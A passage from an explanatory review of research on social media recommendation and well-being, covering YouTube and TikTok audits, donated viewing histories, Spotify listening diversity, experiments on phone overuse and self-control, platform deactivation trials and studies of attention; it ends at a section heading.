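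Milli's team then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the twenty or so tweets each reader had rated. These were less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked tweets. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and readers' feelings about the two parties were not significantly better than with the engagement ranking. A real platform might do better because it could choose from thousands of posts. Civil posts by opponents may have been scarce among the twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement.

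The participants reacted to individual tweets on one occasion, so the results don't show whether their feelings lasted. The chronological tweets also came from accounts that many participants had probably found through the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that such accounts keep affecting what people see after they turn ranking off. Milli and colleagues therefore probably measured what ranking added to a feed it had already influenced, so its full effect could be larger.

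### Bots that copied real viewers

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two methods. The researchers took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing was recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. For each of 125 histories, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations for 60 videos. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage.

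All four bots watched similarly moderate videos when their histories were mostly centrist news. When the histories were full of far-right channels, the three bots that followed recommendations watched more moderate videos than the real person had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that people's viewing mostly reflected their own preferences and that recommendations, if anything, moderated it.

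The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when someone loses interest. Bots followed a far-right viewer's history for 30 videos, then switched to the history of a viewer of moderate news. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90, and they declined more slowly for bots that had started with 120 far-right videos.

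This is strong evidence that YouTube wasn't pushing passive viewers towards the far right in 2023, but weaker evidence that recommendations made no difference to the people who watched far-right videos. Suppose that 6 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. A bot that clicks at random will watch far-right videos 20% of the time, while someone who always looks for them can watch only those. The method attributes the whole gap to the person's preference. But that person was also using YouTube's recommendations, and might have watched fewer far-right videos if the sidebar hadn't kept showing them. The experiment doesn't compare that person with someone who saw no recommendations.

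It also takes the person's preferences as given. Many people in the panel had presumably used YouTube for years before the recording began, so earlier recommendations could have shaped part of what the researchers call preference. The researchers limit their conclusions to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm and said it had cut viewing of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%.

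### TikTok accounts that dwell on sadness

For *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International used automated audit accounts to find out what TikTok recommends to children who show an interest in mental health. Researchers set up 40 accounts registered to 13-year-olds in the United States and Kenya, and analysed 31 of them. The accounts ran for just under an hour a day for ten days, and most rewatched videos about mental health and skipped everything else. Reviewers checked 540 of the recommended videos by hand. They classed 17% of those from the first hour and 44% of those from the tenth hour as potentially harmful, a category that included videos romanticising depression or suicide.

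The feeds changed faster when a person ran the account. In the Philippines, 58% of the videos from the twelfth minute on were potentially harmful. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reports a similar test in France with three accounts, again registered to 13-year-olds. Within 20 minutes, mental health videos filled almost the whole feed, and up to half of the videos were sad or depressive. Within three hours, all three accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts. Amnesty asked the European Commission, which had been investigating TikTok since February 2024, to take these findings into account.

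Amnesty's partners then copied parts of one of these viewing histories onto new automated accounts. When sad videos the account had watched made up 4.9% of the history, sad videos made up almost 13% of the next recommendations. When they made up 7.6% of the history, their share of recommendations rose to 16%. Amnesty presents this as the system multiplying the interest a child shows.

But the 4.9% understates that interest, because it seems to be a share of all the videos in the history, including those the researcher skipped. The researcher watched every video about sadness or mental health twice and skipped the rest, so sad videos were a larger share of what the account appeared to like. Any system that learns from watch time would raise their share above 4.9%. The test does show that a fairly small number of sad videos is enough to produce a feed in which one video in eight is sad.

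Across the automated French accounts, depressive and self-harm videos together never exceeded 21.4% of recommendations, far below the rates in the manual tests. Amnesty suggests this is partly because some of the original videos had disappeared and a real phone may send TikTok more information. Another likely reason is that the automated accounts each collected about 200 recommended videos without watching or skipping any, so they recorded TikTok's response to a fixed history. In the manual tests, every sad video that appeared led to another signal of interest.

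*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found that their results were hard to reproduce and soon went out of date. The length of a test can also change its result. Accounts that liked videos at random received a wider range of material at first, and their feeds narrowed only after about 1,000 videos, so a shorter audit could have reached the opposite conclusion. Amnesty found the same pattern two years apart in different countries, which makes an accident of timing unlikely. Still, the French automated test used only 12 accounts, and the manual test used three.

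### Histories donated by TikTok users

European data protection law lets people request the data a company holds about them, and some pass their files to researchers. In the United States, nearly 900 TikTok users gave their histories to The Washington Post, whose analysis appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025). The Post sorted 14.8 million videos by topic. For videos that people watched and videos they skipped, it compared how many of the 50 videos before and the 50 after were on the same topic. On average, it took 1.3 skips to cancel the effect of watching one video about cats or politics, and 2.2 skips for one about mental health.

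If these effects simply add up, they imply a tipping point. Say that each skip counts as −1 and each full viewing as +2.2. A person who watches a fraction f of the mental health videos they receive will see more of them over time if

2.2 × f > 1 − f

which means f > 1 ÷ 3.2, or about 31%. For cats the threshold is 1 ÷ 2.3, or about 43%. Someone who watched 35% of the videos on each topic would gradually get more about mental health and fewer about cats. This matches the complaint of Amy Russell, a 35-year-old donor who couldn't get rid of videos about ADHD but said that her cat videos "disappear really quickly".

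TikTok said the method was incomplete and didn't reflect how its system works. The company is right that a before-and-after comparison can mislead. A person who watches a video about depression to the end may also search for the subject that evening, and the search would bring more such videos. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post, suggested that videos about mental health may stay in people's feeds because people want them only sometimes. If so, the system would still be responding to a person's earlier interest after it had passed.

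Russell's case also shows why a narrowing feed isn't always bad. The ADHD videos led her to seek a diagnosis and treatment, which she says changed her life for the better. She now wants to see fewer of them, but the feed has kept showing them to her.

### Extreme scripts and hidden minorities

Donated histories can make Amnesty's results look exaggerated. Analysis & Numbers' *What the Tech Giants don't want you to know* (2025), a report for Denmark's digital ministry, analysed files from 219 mostly young donors. It estimated that 2% of the videos in their TikTok feeds were potentially harmful, compared with 44% in the tenth hour of Amnesty's first audit. The definitions differ, since the Danish estimate covered explicitly violent or discriminatory videos, but much of the gap must come from behaviour. Amnesty's script rewatched every sad video and skipped everything else for ten hours, which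 few 13-year-olds do, and Amnesty doesn't claim that the script fully represents real users.

An average of 2% is also consistent with very different distributions. Every feed could be 2% harmful, or one person in fifty could have a feed that is 44% harmful while the other forty-nine average 1.1%. In the second case, the Danish sample of 97 TikTok donors would be expected to include about two such people, and might easily include none if the most troubled users were less willing to share their histories.

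There is good evidence that a minority of vulnerable people have feeds very unlike the average. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) compared 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over a month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without. The first group received 335% more dieting videos and 146% more videos focused on appearance, according to figures quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*. The review *TikTok and Eating Disorders* points out that the difference did not depend on which videos people had explicitly liked. It could still have come from which videos they lingered on, so the comparison doesn't show that the feed caused or worsened anyone's illness.

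A British inquest provided the record of one user, Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14. The coroner found that social media had contributed to her death. According to Amnesty International, about 13% of the 16,000 Instagram posts she viewed in her last six months, or roughly 2,000, concerned suicide, depression or self-harm. That share is close to the share of sad videos that TikTok recommended to some of the automated French accounts, so their feeds resembled what a real child can see.

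Audits and records are more useful together. Records can show how many people behave in a given way, and audit accounts can then copy that behaviour. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this for politics. Only about 1% of the histories that included any news showed heavy far-right viewing. A random sample of 125 would have contained one or two of these, so they deliberately included 93. Nobody has published an equivalent study of depressed teenagers on TikTok, perhaps because their histories are much more sensitive.

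### Tastes over a year or more

Streaming services keep long records of the same people, and music offers a way to compare what listeners choose with what software chooses for them. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, represented each song as a list of numbers, so that songs which often share a playlist are close together. They then measured how closely a person's songs cluster around their average. The score for one listener is

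average of cos(song, listener's average song)

where the cosine is 1 for two songs that point in the same direction. A person who plays only one song scores 1. A person who plays two completely unrelated songs equally often scores 0.71.

In July 2019, almost all of more than 100 million Spotify listeners heard more varied music when they searched for it or played their own collections than when it came from Spotify's playlists and radio stations. This could mean that recommendations narrow people's listening, or that people use them when they want more of the same and look for new music themselves.

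Spotify's researchers followed subscribers from July 2018 to July 2019. The correlation between subscribers' scores for listening variety was 0.72 from the first month to the second, and 0.56 over the full year. If most of the variation between neighbouring months is noise, the underlying correlation over the year was about 0.56 ÷ 0.72, or 0.78. Subscribers whose listening became more varied also shifted away from Spotify's recommendations and towards their own collections. The researchers left open which change caused the other.

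These figures suggest that the breadth of people's listening is fairly stable, but they can't rule out a change across all listeners. A correlation compares people with one another, so it would stay high if recommendations narrowed everyone's listening by the same amount. The breadth score can also miss changes in taste, since a listener who moved entirely from jazz to metal could have the same score in both years.

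Other records suggest that the effects vary. *The Impact of Music Streaming on the Similarity of Listening Behavior* (2017) found that people's listening became less similar to that of others after they joined Spotify, and that the change lasted at least five months. Joining Spotify also gives people access to millions of songs, so recommendations may explain little of the change. *Follow the guides*, by researchers at the French research unit Géographie-cités and the streaming company Deezer, analysed a year of complete listening histories from about 9,000 people. It found that recommendations by algorithms and by human editors can push variety in opposite directions, depending on the type of listener.

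Experiments can separate these effects better. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 8.5 million Netflix users, in which better recommendations moved viewing away from the biggest hits and towards moderately popular titles. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite earlier panel studies that followed real YouTube users for many months. On average, their viewing of radical videos did not increase, and it closely matched what they read elsewhere on the web. Neither result fits the claim that recommenders push most people towards extremes, but an average could again hide a few people who changed a lot.

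### The data that would settle the question

Longer records are becoming available. *Modeling Musical Genre Trajectories through Pathlet Learning* (Marey, Laclau and colleagues, 2025) released 17 months of genre histories for 2,000 Deezer users, and some of the YouTube files in the Danish collection go back more than a decade. But the Danish researchers could see only what their donors had watched, not why the system had chosen it. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) noted that existing TikTok research had not linked individual users' changes over time to the recommendations they received.

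A platform would have to release a record of everything it showed each person, including what they skipped, where each item appeared, and whether it came from a search, a followed account or a recommendation. Researchers could then calculate how often a person chose a type of video when it was available. But this rate could also rise because the platform got better at matching videos to the viewer, without any change in the viewer.

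The solution is to fill a small share of the feed at random, so that a rising response to those videos could not be due to better matching. If a person sees 300 videos a day and the platform picks one in every hundred at random from a fixed, varied collection, the person sees about 1,100 random videos a year. If 2% of the collection is about cycling, about 22 of those will be cycling videos. That is too few to detect a change in one person, but 100,000 people would provide 2.2 million observations.

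A rise in users' interest in cycling could reflect a wider fashion or the users getting older. To isolate the recommender's effect, the platform would have to assign new users at random to different rankings, keep them there for a year or more, continue to survey those who quit, and have everyone rate the same clips outside the app. Linking surveys to viewing records is feasible even without a platform's help. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users, invited them to donate their histories and accepted only those covering at least 90 days. But outsiders can't randomise the feed from a user's first day, and without that, even a complete history begins with tastes that some earlier feed may have helped to form.

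## Whether people use feeds more than they want to

Viewing records don't show how long people meant to watch, and many people say they overdo it. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), describes a 2020 survey of about 1,900 American adults. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Critics often call overuse addiction, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently. But "addiction" can mean heavy use, a habit, a self-control problem or a clinical disorder, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

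### Four meanings and their tests

Heavy use is the easiest sign to measure that people use feeds more than they want to, but it is the least informative. *When time slows down* notes that two people can spend the same amount of time on social networks even though only one of them has a problem. A comedian who watches TikTok for four hours a day to find material may be watching as much as planned.

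Economists say a habit has formed when using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. Researchers can test for this by changing someone's use for a few weeks, then stopping the intervention and seeing whether the change lasts. Psychologists usually use "habit" more narrowly, for an action that a cue triggers with little thought, such as opening Instagram when sitting down on a train. Neither kind of habit has to be bad for the person. For example, someone may use an app more each month because they are learning whom to follow.

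A person has a self-control problem if they use something more than they would have chosen in advance. One test is to compare their plans with what they do. Another is to offer them a commitment device, which is a way to restrict their own later use. People who expect to follow their plans have no reason to accept one or pay for it.

A clinical disorder also requires harm. *Searching for Social Media Addiction* notes that the DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, requires significant distress or impairment for every addictive disorder it lists. The DSM-5 lists gambling disorder, but neither it nor the World Health Organization's ICD-11 lists a social media disorder, according to *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents*.

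Social media addiction has no official criteria, so researchers adapt questionnaires written for other addictions. *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes* lists the six symptoms they usually look for. Social media dominates the person's thoughts (salience). They need more of it to get the same pleasure (tolerance), use it to escape unpleasant feelings (mood modification), feel distress without it (withdrawal) and fail when they try to cut down (relapse). Their work or studies suffer (conflict). A high score is a reason for a clinician to look more closely, but it isn't a diagnosis.

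### A payment and a limit

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song define digital addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Their original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2021), reports an experiment designed to measure both. They recruited Android users through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not reveal the topic, and 1,933 people completed the study between March and July 2020. The Phone Dashboard app recorded every five seconds which app each person was using, but not what they viewed in it. The researchers counted time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which came to 153 minutes a day at the start. They call this total social media use, although people also use browsers for many other things.

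To test for habit, they offered a random quarter of participants a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, up to $150. These people learned about the bonus three weeks before it began.

| Three-week period | Bonus | Difference in daily use from people without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not yet announced | – |
| 2 | Announced but not in force | −5 minutes |
| 3 | In force | −56 minutes |
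| 4 | Over | −19 minutes |
| 5 | Over | −12 minutes |

In the last two periods, nobody was paid to stay off their phone. Since a lottery had decided who got the bonus, the remaining difference must come from the three weeks of lower use. Economists call this kind of effect of past use on later use a habit. The experiment doesn't show the mechanism, but Allcott and colleagues mention several possibilities. For example, people may have lost an automatic response to a cue or let some online friendships lapse.

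To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave a separate random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and the app closed once people reached it. A further lottery determined whether they could then extend the limit at once, after a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all.

Setting a limit was optional, but 89% of participants set one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks. Use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The limits would have cut participants' earlier use by 53 minutes a day if strictly applied, but participants often extended them. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for three weeks. This is hard to explain if they were already using their phones as they wanted, though about half of the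 time saved went to other apps on the same phone.

Participants also predicted their own phone use and earned a small reward for accuracy. People with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even after being reminded of their recent use. So most people seem to know roughly how much they will use their phones, and those with self-control problems are rarely just surprised by their own use.

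People also predicted that the bonus would have a lasting effect, but they hardly cut back before the payments began. If they had fully taken habit into account, they would have cut back by 16 minutes a day in that period to make the paid weeks easier. They actually cut back by about an eighth of that, excluding the first days after the announcement.

### From 22 minutes to 31% of use

The study's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This is nearly twice the measured effect of the limits because Allcott and colleagues used a model to estimate how temptation and habit reinforce each other over a longer period.

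In the model, past use builds up a stock of habit. If s is the stock and x is daily use in a three-week period, the stock in the next period is

next s = ρ × (s + x)

and each unit of stock adds λ minutes to daily use. The fading of the bonus effect gives ρ ≈ 0.30 and λ ≈ 1.15. An extra minute a day in one period therefore adds 0.30 × 1.15, or about 0.34 minutes a day, in the next. This matches the fall from 56 minutes to 19.

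The researchers treat temptation as extra value that a person sees in an app in the moment but wouldn't count in advance. They can express it in dollars by comparing the two treatments. A price of $2.50 an hour cut use by 55.9 minutes a day, and the limits cut it by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. The limits therefore had the same effect as a price of $1.09 an hour (24.3 ÷ 55.9 × $2.50).

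Temptation that lasts for years also builds habit. If someone keeps up one extra minute a day indefinitely, the stock rises by 0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43, which adds about 0.49 minutes of daily use. Those 0.49 minutes build more habit in turn, so the total long-run effect of temptation is

24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

or 31% of the original 153 minutes.

This calculation assumes that people would gradually lose their habit if they no longer faced temptation. If so, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that limits and payments affect habits differently. The measured 16% is therefore better supported than the modelled 31%. However, the model also assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which probably makes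 the 31% too low. Most of the researchers' alternative assumptions give larger effects.

Individuals differ widely from the average. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Someone can overuse an app and still be much better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues put the average loss from overuse at only $4.62 over three weeks, because people place a low value on the extra time either way.

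The study is also limited because it took place early in the pandemic, included nobody under 18 and predates much of the growth of short videos. Its surveys guided people through setting time limits that matched their ideal use. Only 5% of those who took the first survey already used an app to limit their phone time, so just adding such a tool to a settings menu would probably have a smaller effect.

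### Leaving for several weeks

If people use a platform more than is good for them, they might feel better after leaving it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. According to *Digital Addiction*, this cut Facebook use by 60 minutes a day and improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The bonus in the later experiment had an effect of the same size on well-being, mainly because people reported better concentration and less distraction. Its effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not significant.

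The collaboration between academics and Meta that tested chronological feeds in 2020 also ran a much larger deactivation trial. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report its emotional effects in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. The trial included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all willing to stay off their platform for $25 a week. A randomly chosen 27% were paid $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the US election. The others were paid $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks, so comparing the groups measures the effect of the five extra weeks.

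Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Either improvement would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the study's many outcomes. The Instagram effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

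We may not learn much from these results about life without social media, because most people replaced one app with another. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer on their phones. Those who left Instagram spent about as much time on their phones as before. So the trial mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsers.

Leaving Facebook also reduced people's knowledge of general news, according to Allcott and Gentzkow's summary of the political results, *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024). Their political views changed little or not at all, according to the NYU page on the same paper.

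Many participants wanted to be paid to leave a platform, but on average they felt slightly better after leaving. This could reflect a self-control problem or a wrong guess about how leaving would feel. Participants could also have reasonably wanted compensation for missing news and invitations, a loss that a question about happiness might not measure.

### Wanting everyone to leave

Even people with perfect self-control may stay on a platform to avoid missing out. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students to put a price on TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. Most studies measure how much someone would need to be paid to leave while everybody else stays. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students what it would be worth to them if everyone left together.

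According to a brief on *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, in the first version of the study, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while others stayed. But they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

These two answers are consistent if people dislike being the only one off the platform. Compared with staying, quitting TikTok while everyone else stays makes a user $59 worse off, and quitting along with everyone else makes them $28 better off. Having everyone else off TikTok is therefore worth $59 + $28 = $87 to someone who has quit. For Instagram, the figure is $57.

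The brief estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platforms exist. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* gives 60% and 46% from a 2024 version. The exact shares depend on the analysis, and students at American colleges may care unusually strongly about what their classmates use. But the result means a platform's popularity is poor evidence that its users are glad it exists. It also means better self-control might not help them much, since each student is choosing sensibly given what the others do.

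Overuse and fear of missing out may also reinforce each other. If one person's late-night scrolling gives friends more posts and messages to answer, they have more reason to stay up too. The 31% estimate leaves out this effect.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims to serve its users but can observe only their engagement. Each user has impulsive preferences, which respond to whatever comes next, and reflective preferences about whether the time was well spent. The platform can't tell from engagement which of the two is driving a user's behaviour.

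As a simplified example, suppose someone opens an app with ten videos worth watching. The reflective self values each of these at 2 points, and values the same time spent on something else at 1 point. The rest of the feed is worth nothing to it. But each further video has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, and the person keeps watching until one doesn't appeal, then closes the app. On average, they watch p ÷ (1 − p) extra videos, each of which leaves the reflective self 1 point worse off.

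| Feed | Worthwhile videos | p | Expected videos watched | Net value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| More tempting | 10 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Very tempting | 10 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Extremely tempting | 10 | 0.95 | 29 | −9 |
| More worthwhile | 20 | 0.50 | 21 | 19 |

Making the original feed very tempting raises viewing from 11 videos to 19 but removes nearly all its value. Adding ten good videos to the original feed raises viewing to 21 and doubles its value. The platform would see similar increases in engagement from both changes. Kleinberg and colleagues also concluded, more generally, that whether more engagement makes users happier depends on which features of the content the platform changes to get it.

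In the example, a reflective self that understands the situation will delete the app once p exceeds about 0.91, because the whole session is then worth less than doing something else. The full model can also produce this pattern, in which engagement rises steadily until users abruptly quit. A company that optimised for retention would keep p below that point, but it could get close enough to leave users barely better off than if they did something else. If their friends were on the app, the company could push p even higher.

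Facebook's two-year test fits this account, since people whose feed didn't penalise clickbait used it more at first but less in the end. But they may simply have grown bored, without any conflict between two selves. The model shows that engagement can mislead even a well-meaning company, but not how often this happens.

### Whether addiction is the right word

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argued in 2025 that most people who think they are addicted to Instagram have a habit instead. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), Anderson and Wood surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram. Of these, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction.

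Anderson and Wood suspected that the news media had encouraged the addiction label. They found 4,383 American articles from a three-year period that mentioned "social media addiction" and only 50 that mentioned "social media habit". They then ran an experiment with 824 other users to test whether the label does harm. People who first reflected on their Instagram use as an addiction felt less in control of it, and blamed themselves and the platform more, than people who answered the same questions without doing so. The experiment measured how people felt, so it doesn't show that the label makes them use Instagram more.

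The 2% is about eight people. Estimates also vary with the questionnaire, the cut-off and the population. *Hooked on virtual social life* found that 5% of its sample scored at least 19 points on the Bergen scale, a common questionnaire based on the six symptoms. *Physical activity and social media addiction* cites a combined estimate from 51 studies of 18.4% among university students, whereas Anderson and Wood's participants had an average age of 44.

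People who call themselves addicted may mean that they keep using Instagram for longer than they intended, rather than that they have a disorder. If so, many of them could be right, because the limits experiment found that sort of problem in far more than 2% of people.

Another objection to the label comes from the psychology of drug addiction. People addicted to a drug often want it more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or even less, and they keep seeking it after it has lost its appeal. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, looked for these patterns in TikTok users. They measured wanting by how willing people were to work for time on the app.

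In one experiment, 95 people were no keener to work for access to TikTok than for access to Netflix, although they enjoyed TikTok less. In another, 122 people who described themselves as addicted to TikTok were no keener to work for access to it than 113 who didn't. The researchers also made TikTok less enjoyable by turning it grey and silent. If the self-described addicts were addicted, they should have been insensitive to this change, but the researchers did not find that they were.

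This counts against a close analogy with drugs, but the evidence that wanting was equal is weak. The data were about three times as likely if people wanted TikTok and Netflix equally as if they didn't. For equal wanting between the two groups of TikTok users, the ratio was only one and a half. Netflix is also a demanding comparison because people can have trouble switching it off too.

Clinicians who defend the label "addiction" draw on their experience with patients. Bradley Zicherman, who directs a youth recovery clinic at Stanford, told Scientific American in *Is social media addictive?* that social media addiction is a real condition and compared feeds to slot machines, which pay out unpredictably. Jenny Radesky of the American Academy of Pediatrics treats addictive use as a severe form of a broader problem, which the academy prefers to call "problematic Internet use". In Science Media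 Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), the psychologist Esther Rincón described very serious cases among children and adolescents, involving school failure and family conflict. She added that patients rarely come in because of Instagram itself, and that digital problems often accompany anxiety, depression or substance addiction.

A survey of middle-aged adults can easily miss such cases, and a condition can exist without being listed in a diagnostic manual. But studying patients at a clinic can't establish how common a condition is or whether social media caused it. The evidence best supports calling the common problem a self-control problem and reserving "addiction" for people whose use seriously harms their lives.

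### How much of this is due to ranking

People open apps partly because of how the feed is ranked, but also because of notifications, friends and having a phone within reach. Most of these studies changed several of those factors at once.

| Study | What differed | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, payments and limits | Time on six kinds of app | Everything in those apps, including feeds, notifications and friends |
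| Allcott and colleagues, election trial | Access to Facebook or Instagram, with Messenger still available | The platform as a whole, apart from private messages |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | Whether other students also leave | Friends and classmates |
| Gunschera and colleagues | TikTok or Netflix; colour and sound | The whole app, and how it looks and sounds |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | How tempting and how valuable the content is | Ranking, but only in theory |

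The phone alone can't explain the results, because people didn't want to cut everything they did on it. In the 2020 survey, participants wanted to use Facebook 22% less on average, but they were content with their use of email and maps and wanted slightly more music and podcasts. Ranking can't be the whole explanation either, because messaging and games were also among the things people most wanted to cut, and neither depends on a ranked feed. The election trial's report cites a study which found that Facebook harmed students' mental health when it arrived at their colleges in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed.

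There is better evidence that ranking increases the time people spend on feeds. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram after researchers switched ranking off, and engaged more on X after researchers switched it on. But people might spend longer on a ranked feed because it is better. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that make people want to allow themselves more time in future from those that make them want to restrict it.

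Researchers could tell these explanations apart by combining the two kinds of experiment. They would randomly assign people to a ranked or a chronological feed, give them time to get used to it, then ask how long they planned to spend on it and let them set time limits. If ranking mainly makes a feed more worthwhile, people with the ranked feed should plan longer sessions and set looser limits than those with the chronological one. If ranking mainly makes a feed harder to leave, they should exceed their planned time by more and set tighter limits.

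## Effects on the ability to concentrate

To show that feeds weaken concentration, researchers have to test people while they are doing something other than using a feed. Long hours on a feed or trouble closing it don't show this, because a person who can't stop watching TikTok at midnight may still concentrate well on an exam the next morning.

### What the tests measure

Psychologists usually measure sustained attention with a dull task. In the gradual-onset continuous performance task, or gradCPT, pictures of cities and mountains fade into one another for several minutes. People press a key for every city, which is nine pictures in ten, and do nothing for a mountain. When their minds wander, they miss cities or press for mountains. The score is

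d′ = z(share of cities pressed) − z(share of mountains pressed)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. Someone who presses for 98% of cities and 24% of mountains scores 2.76. Cutting the wrong presses to 20% raises the score to 2.90.

Inhibition is the ability to hold back an action. In go/no-go tasks, people make one response so often that it becomes automatic, then have to withhold it. The gradCPT also requires this, so its score reflects both sustained attention and inhibition. In the Stroop test, people instead name the colour a word appears in while ignoring its meaning.

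Prospective memory is remembering to do something later, such as taking a pill at lunchtime, while busy with something else. In laboratory tests, people do one task and must respond differently when a particular cue appears.

Questionnaires cover more of daily life than a five-minute test, but they depend on how people judge themselves or their children. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who were paid to use social media less reported better concentration, but they did not take an attention test.

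### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, did use one. They recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone users, with an average age of 32, who agreed to install an app that cut their phones off from the internet for two weeks. Calls and texts still worked, and people could go online on a computer. A random half blocked the internet for the first two weeks and the others for the next two. These are the average gradCPT scores:

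| Group | Start | After two weeks | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked in weeks 1–2 | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Blocked in weeks 3–4 | 2.85 | 2.81 | 3.00 |

Each group improved while its members' phones were offline. Practice doesn't explain the first group's gain, because the waiting group took the test just as often and didn't improve. Across both groups, attention improved by 0.23 standard deviations, well-being by 0.45 and mental health by 0.56. The standard deviation here measures how much people's changes varied, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the effects on political attitudes.

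Castelo and colleagues equate the gain in attention to about ten years of age-related decline, or a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and adults with ADHD. The gain was less dependable for individuals, 58.5% of whom scored higher after the block than before it. They also report that 91% improved on at least one of the three outcomes, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 87.5% would do so if the three scores moved up or down at random and independently.

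Only 266 people set up the block, and 119, about a quarter of those who had agreed to take part, kept it on for at least ten of the fourteen days. Daily phone use in the first group still fell from 314 minutes to 161. The attention results come from the 244 people who had valid results on all three tests, and people who stayed in the study had better attention to begin with than those who left.

Attention improved by 0.26 standard deviations among people who kept to the block and by 0.23 among everyone, so those who didn't keep to it must have improved almost as much. Castelo and colleagues think that cutting down may be enough, which is plausible, since most of those who finished the study had set up the block and used it part of the time. But expectation would produce the same pattern, because people who expect to feel sharper may try harder on a five-minute test. Participants knew that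 the study was about smartphones and well-being, and 83% were keen to use their phones less.

The self-reports show how much expectation could matter. People in the waiting group reported fewer lapses of attention after two weeks, before they had blocked anything, yet their test scores hadn't improved. The test results are therefore more believable than the questionnaire answers, though they would be more believable still if the comparison group had received another treatment they expected to help.

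If the gain in attention is real, it appeared within two weeks, so at least part of the phones' earlier effect on these people was reversible. The study doesn't show which of the phone's functions was responsible, because the block removed feeds along with email, news and web browsing. None of the explanations the researchers tested, including sleep and time spent offline, accounted for the gain.

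### Ten minutes of TikTok

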